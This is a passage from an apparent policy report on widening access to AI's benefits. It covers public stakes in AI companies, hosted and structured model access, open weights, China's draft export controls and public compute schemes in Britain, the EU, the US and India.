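OpenAI's proposal is separate from the 26 per cent of the company that its nonprofit foundation already holds. A wealth fund moves wealth from a company's owners to the public only if the company gives it shares or sells them below their value. If a government pays $10 billion for shares worth $10 billion, citizens have exchanged one asset for another. They will gain if AI companies do better than investors expect and lose if they do worse.

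The size of the stake matters more than its legal form. Anthropic is valued at about $1.5 trillion, so a 1 per cent stake would be worth roughly $44 for each of about 340 million Americans, and a 5 per cent stake about $220. Half the company would be worth about $2,200 each. If the public kept those shares and spent 4 per cent of their value a year, each person would receive about $88 a year. These amounts would be larger if the law covered all the leading companies.

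A company could give the public a 50 per cent stake by issuing it as many new shares as already exist, which would halve the claim of every existing shareholder. Pension savers hold some of the existing shares, so part of the transfer would be from one group of ordinary citizens to another. Investors would also wonder whether the state might take a larger stake later, and they could demand a higher return before funding the next American AI company.

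### Owning before the profits arrive

Saffron Huang and Sam Manning argue in the magazine *Noema* for spreading ownership before AI produces its largest profits, rather than letting a few companies become very rich and redistributing the money later through taxes or a windfall clause. Manning also co-wrote the benefit-sharing report from the Centre for the Governance of AI.

One reason to give the public shares early is that AI companies may be harder to tax once they are rich. A company that already earns trillions can spend heavily on lawyers and lobbyists, as Jan Leike pointed out about the windfall clause, and a government that depends on its systems may hesitate to tax it. If the public already owns shares, then to keep the money for itself the company would have to take something away from millions of owners, which is politically much harder than resisting a new tax.

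The public may have to pay more for shares than early private investors did. Anthropic was valued at $965 billion after it raised money in May 2026 and about $1.5 trillion in November, although part of the increase was newly raised cash. Most of the gain went to private investors, because the public could not buy the shares until the end of that period. A government that had invested early would have needed to back many AI companies, including some that are now worthless, because nobody knew in advance which would do well.

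Shares could also act as insurance. If AI makes companies far richer by replacing workers, people who lose wages would own shares that had risen in value. This works only if the shares are in the companies that profit. Workers replaced by a rival's product would gain nothing from a stake in Anthropic, and so far Nvidia has made far more profit from AI than Anthropic has. A fund that held shares in AI developers, chip makers and businesses that use AI would insure people much better, which is a reason to prefer OpenAI's proposal to a fund tied to one company.

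Early ownership can also fail if people sell too soon. In the early 1990s Russia gave almost every citizen a voucher to exchange for shares in state companies. Many people who needed cash sold theirs cheaply, and company managers and a few wealthy buyers built up large holdings. A poor family may reasonably take $50 today over shares that might be worth $500 in ten years. A common fund that keeps the shares and pays out the income prevents this, but people then have to trust whoever runs it.

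### A state that owns what it regulates

The main objection to state ownership is that the government also regulates these companies. Suppose a safety agency wants to delay a new model, and the news would cut the developer's value by a tenth. If the developer were worth $1.5 trillion, a state that owned 5 per cent of it would lose $7.5 billion on paper, and a state that owned half would lose $75 billion. Officials might still order the delay, but they and the company's lobbyists would know how much the Treasury stood to lose.

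A government that owns a stake in one AI developer has a reason to favour it over its competitors when awarding contracts, issuing export licences or investigating a merger. Taxes also give governments a financial interest in the companies they regulate, but they apply to every company on the same terms. The United States takes 21 per cent of corporate profits in federal tax, which is a larger claim than a 5 per cent stake. In August 2025 the US government took about a tenth of the chip maker Intel in exchange for grants it had already promised, and it has since both owned shares in Intel and regulated Intel's rivals.

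Non-voting shares would keep ministers out of the company's daily decisions, but the state would still have an interest in the company's profits. Spreading the holdings across the whole industry would address favouritism between companies, but the government would still have a reason to protect the industry as a whole, for example from strict safety rules or foreign competitors.

State ownership would also give a government a financial reason, in addition to its security concerns, to stop other countries from learning how to build advanced AI. If the government paid its citizens from AI shares, it would lose money every time a company cut into its own profits by giving a strong model away.

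The risk to public finances would be large too. A fall in AI shares would shrink the fund and cut tax revenue from the same companies at the same time. Norway built its oil fund to avoid this kind of problem. The fund invests only outside Norway, in thousands of companies, so that its value does not rise and fall with the national economy. The value of an American fund full of American AI shares would be tied to the American economy.

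### What a fund for other countries would need

The three national plans would pay Americans or the American government. That is because Congress, which can compel a company in California to hand over shares, answers to American voters, who have little reason to give the proceeds to people in Malawi or Bangladesh. Anthropic can give its shares to anyone, but nobody can make it choose people abroad. Shah, one of the fund's four managers, also runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, which works on health care in low- and middle-income countries, so at least one of the people deciding has experience helping people abroad.

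Governments outside the United States can buy shares in Anthropic now that it trades on a stock exchange. Rich countries with large savings can do this easily. A poor country would have to borrow the money or take it from services such as clinics, and would then expose its budget to the volatile share price of a foreign company. A fund for these countries would need donated shares, or donors willing to buy shares for them.

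Shares held for people worldwide would need an owner that no single government controls. The Windfall Trust, which would belong to all of humanity, offers one model. An owner abroad would still be subject to American law because the shares are in an American company. The US government could tax the income, freeze the holdings during a dispute or review a purchase on security grounds. Voting rights could make foreign ownership more difficult. Class N shares generally become ordinary voting shares when the holder transfers them to an unrelated party, so if Anthropic's fund gave shares to a foreign public body, that body would also gain votes in an American AI company. A promise not to vote the shares would remove one ground for objection.

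The fund would then need rules for selling shares and paying recipients. If it spent only the dividends, recipients might wait many years. If it sold all its shares at once, the proceeds would depend on one day's share price. A common compromise is to spend a fixed percentage of the fund's average value over several years, which makes payments steadier. Many of the poorest people would also be hard to pay because they have no bank account or official identity document. The fund could send the money to governments or health programmes instead, but it would then have to judge which of them would spend it well.

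Even a well-designed fund would be small compared with the need. If Anthropic's fund spent 4 per cent of its $74 billion each year on the nearly 700 million people in extreme poverty, each would receive about $4 a year. Paying each of them a dollar a day at that spending rate would require a fund with about $6.4 trillion in shares, more than four times the value of the whole company.

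## Use of the models without the weights

Anthropic's fund could pay each of the world's poorest people about $4 a year, enough for six days of a $20 monthly chatbot subscription. A company can also let people use its models directly. For each extra user, the company pays only for the computing power to generate answers, and the weights stay on its own computers.

### From question to answer

Suppose a nurse in Malawi types a question about a child's fever into a chatbot app. The app sends the question, the account details and the earlier part of the conversation to a data centre, probably in another country. The provider's software usually adds instructions on how the model should behave, and a smaller program may check the question for forbidden topics. The model then writes its answer one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Another check may stop the answer before it reaches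 the phone.

The nurse receives a few paragraphs of text. The weights and the provider's instructions stay in the data centre, and with many models so does the full reasoning that the model wrote before its answer. The nurse may learn something about fevers from the text, but it would not help anyone in Malawi build a model.

The provider of a hosted model can record a user's question, the answer, the time, the account and the rough location, and some providers' terms let them train later models on such conversations. A health ministry that gives its clinics a hosted chatbot therefore has to decide what patient information staff may type into it.

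The provider can also limit how many questions people ask, which topics they ask about and which countries have access. In July 2024 OpenAI began to block API access from China, a country it had never officially supported. A provider can replace a model while people are relying on it. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed several older models from ChatGPT at once and restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers only after many had complained. A clinic that had spent months testing its advice tool on one model would have to test it again if the provider replaced that model.

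### Where the idea comes from

Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, gave this arrangement its name and its main justification while AI researchers were debating which models, code and methods to publish. Shevlane pointed out that a model is both information, because people can copy its file, and a tool, because it does useful work on the right computer. A developer can let people use the tool in certain ways without giving them the file.

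Structured access needs two sets of controls. Use controls determine who may use the model and for what. For example, a developer that doesn't want its model to diagnose illnesses could turn away users who plan to do that, which is easier than removing all medical text from the training data. Modification and reproduction controls, which are the reason to withhold the weights, prevent users from altering the model or building a copy that lacks the use controls.

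Shevlane argues that publishing only part of a model does not solve the problem, because no amount of information allows only good uses. In 2019 researchers at Microsoft published a chatbot called DialoGPT but left out the last piece of code it needed to produce text, because its answers were often offensive. Users could do nothing with the model unless they found substitute code online, which gave them full use of it. Laboratories that print DNA to order handle a similar risk differently. They keep the machine, screen each order and send out only the finished DNA.

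Shevlane's main early example was GPT-3, a text model that OpenAI began offering in 2020, to approved users only. Shevlane acknowledges that the motive was partly commercial, and outsiders usually can't tell whether a restriction protects the public or the company's revenue. Shevlane also answers the complaint that structured access concentrates power in the developers. Other bodies could decide who gets access, governments could regulate those decisions, and outside researchers could study a private model through the provider's interface. For most models, however, the developer still decides who gets access. Hosted access can also transfer some knowledge, because a rival can train its own model on the answers.

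### Who gets free or cheap use

Most leading chatbots have a free version with a cap on use. Programmers also get small free allowances. Dennis and colleagues report that in January 2025 Google allowed programmers 50 free requests a day to Gemini 1.5 Pro, then one of its strongest models. That is enough to test an idea but not to run a service for a thousand patients.

Some governments now buy access for everyone. South Korea opened bidding in July 2026 for a free chatbot and public-service agent for all 52 million citizens (Stan, 2026, *South Korea will give all 52 million citizens free AI access*). The scheme runs through 2030, and at least half of the models must be Korean. By late August the government had chosen three groups of companies. TechSpot's *South Korea is giving its entire population free access to AI* reports that users will have no token limits. The rule on Korean models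 also serves self-determination because it gives domestic developers years of guaranteed business, though a country without its own AI companies could not adopt such a rule.

Companies give the largest discounts to customers they hope to keep. On 10 September 2026, OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* announced an agreement that waives the licence fee, normally $15 per user per month, for American federal, state, local and tribal governments and halves their usage prices. Under a similar agreement that California signed on 4 December, state and local agencies get ChatGPT Enterprise with no monthly fee per user and half-price usage, according to OpenAI's *Expanding AI access for California's public servants*. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI follows Anthropic with a discounted ChatGPT deal for California*, notes that the state had made a comparable deal for Anthropic's Claude some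 months earlier. Agencies still pay for every request, so the companies earn more as public servants come to rely on the tools. Rich governments would probably have bought AI systems anyway, so these discounts probably do little to widen access.

The same commercial motive has led companies to offer paid plans free to much poorer people in India. In late 2025 OpenAI offered Indian users a free year of ChatGPT Go, its cheapest paid plan, and Google gave many customers of the mobile network Jio 18 months of its paid Gemini plan. Hundreds of millions of people were eligible for one offer or the other. But both offers were temporary. The first free years of ChatGPT Go were due to end in November 2026, after which users have to pay or return to the free version.

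There are smaller programmes for nonprofits and scientists. Anthropic announced discounts of up to 75 per cent for nonprofits in December 2025, and earlier that year it began offering selected scientists up to $20,000 in credits for its programming interface. Because the credits run out, a laboratory can use them to finish one project but not to support a decade of planned work.

Scientists have also objected to hosted access when they needed to look inside the model. In May 2024 Google DeepMind published AlphaFold 3, which predicts how proteins and other molecules fit together, without releasing its code. Researchers could use it free on a website, but only for non-commercial work, with a daily limit and a restricted list of molecules. The website was enough for a biologist who wanted one protein structure, but not for researchers who wanted to test or improve the method. Hundreds of researchers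 signed a letter complaining that they could not check or reproduce the results. Google DeepMind released the code that November and gave the weights to academics who applied for them.

Companies vet users before giving them access to the most dangerous capabilities. OpenAI judged in September 2026 that its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of cybersecurity risk, and it planned to limit the strongest of those capabilities to trusted testers at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). The September agreement also gives American public-sector cyber defenders extra support and access. Vetting lets defenders repair their systems before attackers have equally good tools. But the benefit depends on who gets access, and providers are much less likely to know of a hospital or bank in a poor country than of an American agency.

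### What a subscription costs

A year of ChatGPT Plus cost $240 in January 2025. That was about 0.3 per cent of average annual income in the United States, at least a fifth in low-income countries, and roughly all of it in Burundi.

When Dennis and colleagues wrote, no leading developer had tried setting prices by local income. In August 2025 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Go, a much cheaper plan than it had sold before, in India at 399 rupees a month (about $4.50). It later sold the same plan in the United States for $8. A year at the Indian price costs about $55, or about 5 per cent of income per head in a country at the top of the low-income group. That is still a lot for a household that spends most of its income on food.

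Further price cuts may be difficult. Film services charge less in poor countries because one more viewer costs them almost nothing, but an AI provider pays for the computing behind every answer. Customers in rich countries could also pretend to be in poor ones to get the lower price. Dennis and colleagues add that companies may already be selling below cost to win users, which would make discounts harder to offer.

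Institutions can buy AI much more cheaply than individuals can, because they pay per token through a programming interface. If a health worker asked 5,000 questions a year, each with about 500 tokens of input and 700 tokens of answer, this would cost about $38 a year at OpenAI's launch price for GPT-5 ($1.25 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens). The model's reasoning also counts as output and could multiply the cost several times. Even at $190 a year, a clinic that treats thousands of patients would pay a few cents for each. Lower subscription prices would mostly help individuals, so a donor trying to reach the poorest people could do more by paying the AI bills of clinics and schools.

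### Where people use AI

Free chatbots have not closed the gap in AI use between rich and poor countries. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report 2026 Q1* (2026) estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who have used a generative AI product, and gives the share of people who have what they need to use one.

| Share of people who | Global North | Global South |
|---|---|---|
| have electricity | 98.1% | 88.9% |
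| have internet access | 90.1% | 65.7% |
| have digital skills | 70.1% | 48.2% |
| used generative AI in early 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% |

The gap in AI use between the North and the South was 12.1 percentage points, up from 9.8 in the first half of 2025. Among people with internet access, about 31 per cent used AI in the North and 23 per cent in the South. If as many people in the South were online as in the North, and the people who came online used AI at the same rate as those already online, use in the South would rise to about 21 per cent, closing nearly half of the gap. The true effect would probably be smaller, since people who are still offline tend to be poorer and less schooled. Bika (2026), in *2bn still offline as AI era takes off*, puts the number of people offline at about 2 billion in November 2026 and the number online at 6.3 billion.

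AI use per head closely follows national income per head, according to a July 2026 Google report cited in *AI也有貧富差距？* (邱, 2026, in Chinese). There are exceptions, though. Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* put use at 70.1 per cent in the United Arab Emirates and only 31.3 per cent in the United States, which ranked 21st.

AI use also depends on language. An earlier edition of Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* found lower use in countries such as Malawi and Laos, whose main languages have little digital text, even after adjusting for income and internet access. Microsoft credits part of the recent growth in Asia to models that handle Asian languages better. With hosted access, the provider decides which languages to improve, and it has little commercial reason to start with Chichewa, which millions of Malawians speak.

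Microsoft estimates these figures by scaling up anonymised usage data from its own platforms to each country's population. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) warns that coverage is thin in Russia, Iran and parts of China. The measure also counts someone who tried a chatbot once the same as someone who uses it all day.

### Does it help? Three trials

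Researchers have tested OpenAI models in businesses, schools and clinics in Kenya and Nigeria. Both countries are poor, although the World Bank classes them as lower-middle-income. In all three trials, the recipients used a model on remote servers and did not receive its weights.

Nicholas Otis and colleagues ran a five-month randomised trial with 640 small-business owners in Kenya. Some got a business adviser on WhatsApp that ran on GPT-4, and the others got a standard business guide. On average the adviser had no detectable effect on revenue and profit. Owners whose businesses were already doing well improved by about 15 per cent, while those whose businesses had been doing badly did about 8 per cent worse. Both stronger and weaker businesses asked for advice, but the weaker ones asked about harder problems. The results by earlier performance are less certain than the average, because each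 half of the sample is small.

A World Bank team led by Martín De Simone ran a six-week after-school programme for several hundred secondary-school students in Benin City, Nigeria. The students practised English with Microsoft Copilot, which then ran on GPT-4, while teachers guided the sessions. Their English scores rose by 0.23 standard deviations compared with students who had lost a lottery for places, enough to move an average student from the 50th to about the 59th percentile. That is a large effect for six weeks, but the other students had no extra lessons, so the trial can't separate the chatbot's contribution from that of the additional hours with a teacher.

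The largest of the three, which OpenAI ran with the Kenyan clinic chain Penda Health, covered 39,849 patient visits at 15 clinics in and around Nairobi in 2025. Some clinicians had a GPT-4o tool in their record system that warned them of possible mistakes as they worked. Independent doctors who reviewed a sample of the records found 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors among the clinicians with the tool. The share of patients who still felt unwell afterwards did not differ significantly between the two groups. OpenAI had an interest in a good result, but the reviewing doctors were not its employees.

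Penda's own engineers built the tool, and managers had to coach clinicians to act on its warnings. Local staff therefore learned how to use AI, though not how to make it. The models of 2026 are far stronger than the ones in these trials and might produce larger gains. But schools would still need teachers to run the lessons, and clinics would still need managers to follow up the warnings.

### What open weights add

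Unlike a user of hosted access, a recipient of open weights can train the model further on its own language or medical guidelines, keep patient records on its own computers and go on using the same version for years. The provider can't raise the price or close the account. India's national AI programme relies on open models partly for this reason. The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* also recommends that developing countries adapt small, cheap models to local needs instead of trying to build the largest ones.

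Chinese companies now lead in open weights. *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (荣, 2026, in Chinese) places DeepSeek-V4-Pro among the world's ten most capable models and reports that DeepSeek has published its complete weights under a licence that lets anyone use, change and sell the model. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max also have open versions.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion weights, which take up 1.6 terabytes at one byte each. An Nvidia H200 chip holds 141 gigabytes, so running the model takes at least 12 of them. At roughly $30,000 a chip, that is $360,000 before electricity and staff, and a busy service needs several sets of chips. Few clinics could afford this, and most users of the largest open models rent them from a company that hosts them. These users still have some protection, because many companies can host the same model. If one withdraws, users can move to another, and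 competition between hosts keeps prices close to the cost of computing.

Users who have downloaded a model's open weights can keep using that model, but they aren't entitled to the next one. Baidu keeps the weights of its large model ERNIE 5.0 to itself, and any developer that now publishes its weights could stop.

A developer that releases a model's weights also loses the control over misuse that hosting allows. That control is worth less the sooner open models catch up with hosted ones. The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that open models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. If the same gap held for cyberattack skills, limiting a release to vetted users would give defenders about three months to prepare. That may be enough to repair the most important software, but not to replace old equipment in hospitals and power stations. Withholding the weights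 is more valuable when open developers would take years to reach the same capability.

### China's draft export rules

The Chinese government may decide how long strong open models continue to be released. 荣 reports that the government's draft export controls of October 2026 would restrict the export of a large model's core technology if the model meets any one of three conditions: training took at least 10^26 operations, the model has at least 2 trillion parameters (weights), or its ability ranks among the world's top ten. The draft would also ban the export of models trained on what China classes as core national data. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the ban would also cover AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by themselves, if they serve critical infrastructure, defence or core government work.

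Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and ERNIE 5.0 all exceed 2 trillion parameters, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro meets the ranking test. The draft exempts technology that is already public, so it would not restrict the open models, but it would restrict ERNIE 5.0. Baidu could still sell access to ERNIE 5.0 abroad through a website or programming interface, but it would need a licence to install the model on a foreign customer's servers. This is the arrangement Shevlane described, except that a state would control it.

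The exemption covers models that are already public, but a new release may need permission. ChinaTechNews's *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that by 22 October DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had completed the registration for releasing models openly and licensing them abroad. The quick registration is a good sign for recipients of open weights, but the government can also refuse to register a release. Public comment on the draft closed on 15 November.

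Hosted access from China isn't guaranteed either. AsiaOne cites a July Reuters report that officials had talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI about limiting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models.

### Models that nobody outside can use

A promise of access usually covers the models a company has released, which may not include its strongest ones. In August 2026 Anthropic described a model it called Model 2, which staff used heavily for coding and producing data. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company had no plans to release it and said it often trains experimental models only for its own research.

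By November the gap between the companies' internal and public models had widened. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources and reported that both companies held models far more powerful than their public ones. Many employees no longer believed that anyone could release these models safely, and some wanted to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases.

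If companies reserved their best models for internal use, they could keep every promise of access while that access became less valuable. The public would still have a free chatbot, but the companies' own engineers and scientists would work with something much better. A company could instead pledge to offer the public a model no more than, say, six months behind the best one it uses internally. That would put pressure on the company to release a model it considered dangerous, which is a good reason for a careful developer not to make such a pledge.

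Companies could still share what an unreleased model produces. Mills describes one option in which the strongest models stay inside the companies and outsiders benefit through products for science, mathematics and business. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, and anyone can now read and build on the proof without access to the model. A vaccine design or a better crop variety could spread in the same way. The company would choose which problems the model works on, and it might delay work on a disease that mainly affects poor countries.

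## Public computing power

Public compute is computing power for AI that a public body pays for and allocates to users who could not buy it. A university or small company can use it to build or adapt its own model, whereas a country that relies on hosted access is limited to what the provider has chosen to build. Public compute is usually measured in GPU-hours. One GPU-hour is an hour on one graphics processing unit (GPU), the type of chip that trains and runs most AI models. A team with 10,000 GPU-hours could use 100 chips for about four days or ten chips for about six weeks.

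### From application to final report

The British government provides public computing power through the AI Research Resource. It pays for two supercomputers, Isambard-AI at the University of Bristol and Zenith at the University of Cambridge, and will have invested over £350 million in them by 2030. UKRI, the national research funding agency, gives the rules for the smallest grants in its notice *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers*. Successful applicants receive up to 10,000 GPU-hours, which they must use within three months, but no money.

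An applicant explains what the project will do and names everyone who will use the machine. Each person needs an official email address from their organisation. Staff then judge whether the project uses AI in a new way, what it will produce and whether it supports government priorities. They sort the applications into three tiers and serve the top tier first. If there are too few computing hours for that tier, they allocate them partly by lottery and give priority to first-time users. Any hours left go to the middle tier, also partly by lottery. Successful teams can usually start about a month after applying.

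Applying for a large grant is more demanding. The UK government's *AI open access call* (2026) offered 8 million GPU-hours on Isambard-AI, in grants of 50,000 to 1.4 million hours. Applicants review up to five of each other's proposals, and anyone who misses the review deadline has their own proposal rejected. They must also show that they have used GPUs before and that their research needs more of them.

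Companies have to share the cost. In the smallest grants, computing time can make up at most 70 per cent of the cost of a small firm's feasibility study, and at most 25 per cent of the cost of a large firm's product development. The company pays the rest, which is mostly staff costs.

Once approved, a team logs in from its own office and submits jobs, stating how many chips each one needs and for how long. Software on the supercomputer puts the jobs in a queue and deducts the hours they use from the team's allowance. A team that has used more than 90 per cent of a small grant can ask once for an extra 50 per cent. The government can pause a project on a large grant if it needs the machine for urgent national work.

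EuroHPC JU, the body that runs the European Union's public supercomputers, requires users to acknowledge the machines in their publications and submit a report when their allocation ends.

### Bare machines and ready-made platforms

Dennis and colleagues distinguish two ways of renting computing power in the cloud. With infrastructure as a service, the user gets direct access to the hardware and sets up nearly everything else. With platform as a service, the provider has already installed the tools for training and running models.

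Suppose a university in Malawi wants to adapt an open speech model to Chichewa. On bare machines, its engineers would have to install the software, divide the work among the chips and save the model regularly in case a chip failed. They could change any part of the process, and they would learn a great deal. On a platform, they would upload their recordings, choose some settings and start the training. This would take far less skill, but the team could do only what the platform allowed and might find it hard to move its work elsewhere.

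The US National AI Research Resource offers both computing power and hosted access to AI models. The National Science Foundation, which leads it, lists contributions that include $20 million in Microsoft cloud credits and $24 million of computing on Nvidia's cloud platform. Anthropic contributed hosted access to Claude for ten researchers working on climate change.

### Four schemes in 2026

The American scheme began as a pilot in January 2024. It was due to expire in January 2026, but Government Executive (2026) reports that it is becoming a permanent part of the NSF's research infrastructure. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) reports that the NSF has awarded the San Diego Supercomputer Center $35 million over five years to run it. The money pays for a national portal, training and user support, while federal agencies and private partners provide the computing. The pilot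 served about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years. One cloud company, Voltage Park, donated a million GPU-hours, an eighth of what Britain offered in a single call.

Britain plans to expand its public AI computing at least twentyfold by 2030 and has committed an extra £1 billion to the expansion. In October 2026, Zenith replaced Dawn, an older Cambridge machine in the scheme that had supported over 350 projects.

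The EU has the largest programme. EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories/AI Gigafactories* (2026) describes 19 "AI factories", each of which combines a supercomputer with data, training and technical support. Investment in these and the EU's other supercomputers is about €10 billion for 2021 to 2027. Start-ups and small firms can use the factories free of charge. According to Interface's *The European Union's AI Factories* (2025), a small trial can begin within two working days, and a project that needs more than 50,000 GPU-hours can begin within ten working days. Since December 2021 the EU has given 2,334 projects time on its supercomputers, many of them unrelated to AI.

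Even the most advanced factories can develop only "middle-range AI models", according to the Council of the EU (2025). The EU therefore wants to add up to seven gigafactories, each with more than 100,000 AI chips. Industry would build and run them, and governments would commit to buying computing time. EuroHPC JU expects this to attract more than €20 billion of private investment (*The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call*, 2026). Bids closed on 12 November 2026. The winners are due to be chosen in early 2027, and their gigafactories should start operating within 18 months.

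Companies own most of the chips in India's scheme. They bid to supply them, and the government pays part of the hourly price for approved users. IANS (2026) reports that by March the pool had 38,231 GPUs, available to start-ups and academics at about ₹65 (roughly 70 US cents) an hour. The companies' lowest bids had averaged nearly ₹115, according to Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026). Developers of large general-purpose models pay nothing, according to Outlook Business' *Govt Offers 100% Subsidy under IndiaAI Mission to Start-ups*.

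By August, India had approved 9.3 million GPU-hours for 237 projects, and 20 proposals to build Indian models (*Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026)). The whole pool could supply that much time in about ten days. The 9.3 million hours may leave out chips set aside for the model builders, but a senior official also told Business Standard in October that "there is not enough uptake of GPUs in India right now". The government now plans to let suppliers sell spare capacity to customers anywhere in the world. It will buy five years of computing time on its next 10,000 chips in advance and hand it out as people apply.

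Two weeks later, Business Standard's *Artificial intelligence's next big bottleneck in India is a very small chip* (2026) reported that Indian AI companies were struggling to get chips, memory and power. Both reports can be true if the pool's chips or terms don't suit these companies. In Singh's *India's AI compute race* (2026), a consultant complains that leases last no more than seven days, which is risky for a team in the middle of adapting a model. A research executive adds that many of the chips are better suited to running models than to training large ones.

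### What poorer countries can use

Public compute schemes are mostly in rich countries, as Dennis and colleagues point out, and India is the main exception among the four. In 2024 the United Nations' advisory body on AI reported that none of the 100 most powerful computing clusters able to train large models was in a developing country. The body proposed a global fund that would, among other things, give such countries shared computing power. In February 2026 Secretary-General António Guterres set a target of $3 billion for a fund of this kind, but the fund was still a proposal and depended on voluntary contributions.

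*International Institutions for Advanced AI* had described a related body, a Frontier AI Collaborative, that would bring advanced AI to underserved societies much as Gavi, the Vaccine Alliance, brings them vaccines. According to the paper, such a body might do little for development where people lacked the skills and infrastructure to use AI.

Smaller offers include an AI hub in Rome, which Italy and the UN Development Programme opened in 2025 to help African companies find computing power, data and training. In 2024 the US government announced a partnership that pledged $100 million for AI access and training in developing countries. Development banks have mostly financed data centre buildings, which provide power, cooling and a network connection, but the chips have to be funded separately. In 2025 the International Finance Corporation, the World Bank's private-sector lender, agreed to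 lend $100 million to Raxio, which builds data centres in several African countries.

Applicants from Tunisia, Moldova, Ukraine, Armenia and several other countries outside the EU can apply for free time on the EU supercomputers acquired before 2020. None of these is a low-income country, and the newest machines are excluded. Still, the offer shows that a wealthy group of countries can give poorer neighbours access to its machines without shipping any chips.

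### How far public budgets go

| System | AI chips | Main users |
|---|---|---|
| Isambard-AI, Bristol | 5,448 | British researchers and companies |
| Jupiter, Jülich (Germany) | 24,000 | European researchers and companies |
| India's pool, across about 15 suppliers | 38,231 | Indian start-ups, universities and public bodies |
| A planned EU gigafactory | More than 100,000 | European companies and public bodies |
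| Colossus, Memphis, in 2025 | 200,000 | The AI company xAI |

The gap in spending is even wider. Anthropic has committed roughly $900 billion, mostly to computing, and the part that Zinner lists as due in the year after September 2026 comes to about $8 million an hour. At that rate, Anthropic would spend as much as India's entire five-year AI budget of just over $1 billion in less than a week, and as much as the EU's €10 billion in about two months. The comparison exaggerates the gap in research, because much of Anthropic's computing goes to answering customers' questions.

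A public scheme could still train a model that would have led the field a few years ago. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* cites estimates that the computing cost of training a model of a given ability falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, the computing for GPT-4, which cost an estimated $78 million in 2022, would cost less than $1 million by 2026. Britain's largest grant, 1.4 million GPU-hours, would be worth about $2 million at the lowest Indian bids for comparable chips. Interface reports that Swiss researchers trained a model with 70 billion weights on a public machine with 10,752 chips. Sarvam AI, one of the companies India supports, has released a model with 105 billion weights. The largest open models have more than a trillion weights.

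A scheme can make many small grants or a few large ones. India's 237 projects received an average of about 39,000 hours, which is enough to adapt a model but not to train a large one. Hari Balaji, a partner at the consultancy EY India, told Singh that the country should concentrate its chips on "a few deserving players" because scale matters so much in training advanced models. Spreading the hours more widely would probably produce useful services sooner, since most companies asking for Indian chips want to run existing models.

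### The means without the method

Computing time lets a team train a model, but the team has to work out for itself how to choose data, arrange the training and fix what goes wrong. Training costs have fallen partly because methods have improved, and leading companies keep many of their methods secret. A public team that relies on published methods will therefore get a weaker model from the same number of hours. After the grant ends, however, the team will keep the know-how it gained.

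Many teams avoid the problem by starting from an open model that someone else has already trained. Public compute is therefore more useful while companies keep publishing the weights of strong models. If China's export controls led to fewer open releases, a university with a generous grant might have the chips to adapt a good model but no recent one to start from.

Data can be scarcer than chips. Omprakash Subbarao of the Indian Institute of Science's research arm told Singh that "50,000 H100s", a leading Nvidia chip, "will not save you" if there is too little text in Indian languages to train on. The Indian government gave its datasets platform ₹199.55 crore of the mission's ₹10,371.92 crore, according to a reply published by the Rajya Sabha (2024), the upper house of parliament. That is about 2 per cent, while computing takes over 40 per cent. *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong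 half* (Sahdev, 2026) argues that these priorities should be reversed, because competition will make computing cheaper whether or not India pays for it.

Sahdev's argument is strong for a team that needs only a modest amount of computing power and can wait a few years. It is weaker for a team that needs chips now, when Indian companies are struggling to find them. But a good collection of recordings in a minority language would still be useful after today's chips are obsolete, and foreign companies are unlikely to make one.

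The remaining needs depend on where the chips are. A country that hosts its own chips needs reliable electricity and cooling. A gigafactory would draw 100 to 250 megawatts, and all of Malawi's power stations together can produce only a few hundred. A cluster of 1,000 chips needs little more than one megawatt, so many poor countries could run one, though power cuts would interrupt it. Renting time on a distant machine avoids the electricity problem but requires a good connection, and in sub-Saharan Africa only 37 per cent of people were online in 2023. A university in the capital may have a fast enough line even if most of the country doesn't.

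Both remote access and local machines require skilled staff. Chips can become outdated while a country trains people to use them, so a scheme for poorer countries should probably start with remote access and support from engineers, then add local machines once there are enough users to keep them in use. The American scheme already provides training and user support along with computing power.

### Could public compute help someone train a dangerous model?

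Someone might use public chips to train a model that writes malware or helps design a weapon. Schemes can reduce this risk by checking applicants and limiting how much computing they get. Britain's grants go to people with contracts at recognised organisations, and its large grants also require applicants to explain how they will handle ethical issues.

The limits allow far less computation than the most advanced training uses. If each chip performs about 4 × 10^14 operations a second in practice, 1.4 million GPU-hours would allow roughly 2 × 10^24 operations, about a fiftieth of the 10^26 threshold in China's draft export controls. Britain sets no limit on applications per researcher, so a user could try to combine several small grants, but each project would have to pass its own review.

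Limits on the size of allocations do little against misuse that needs little computing. Fine-tuning an open model to remove its safeguards can take far fewer than 10,000 GPU-hours, so staff have to guard against it by reading proposals and noticing when a project changes. Someone with bad intentions could also rent the same chips from a commercial cloud company, perhaps with fewer questions, so public compute adds little danger as long as its checks are at least as strict as those of commercial providers.

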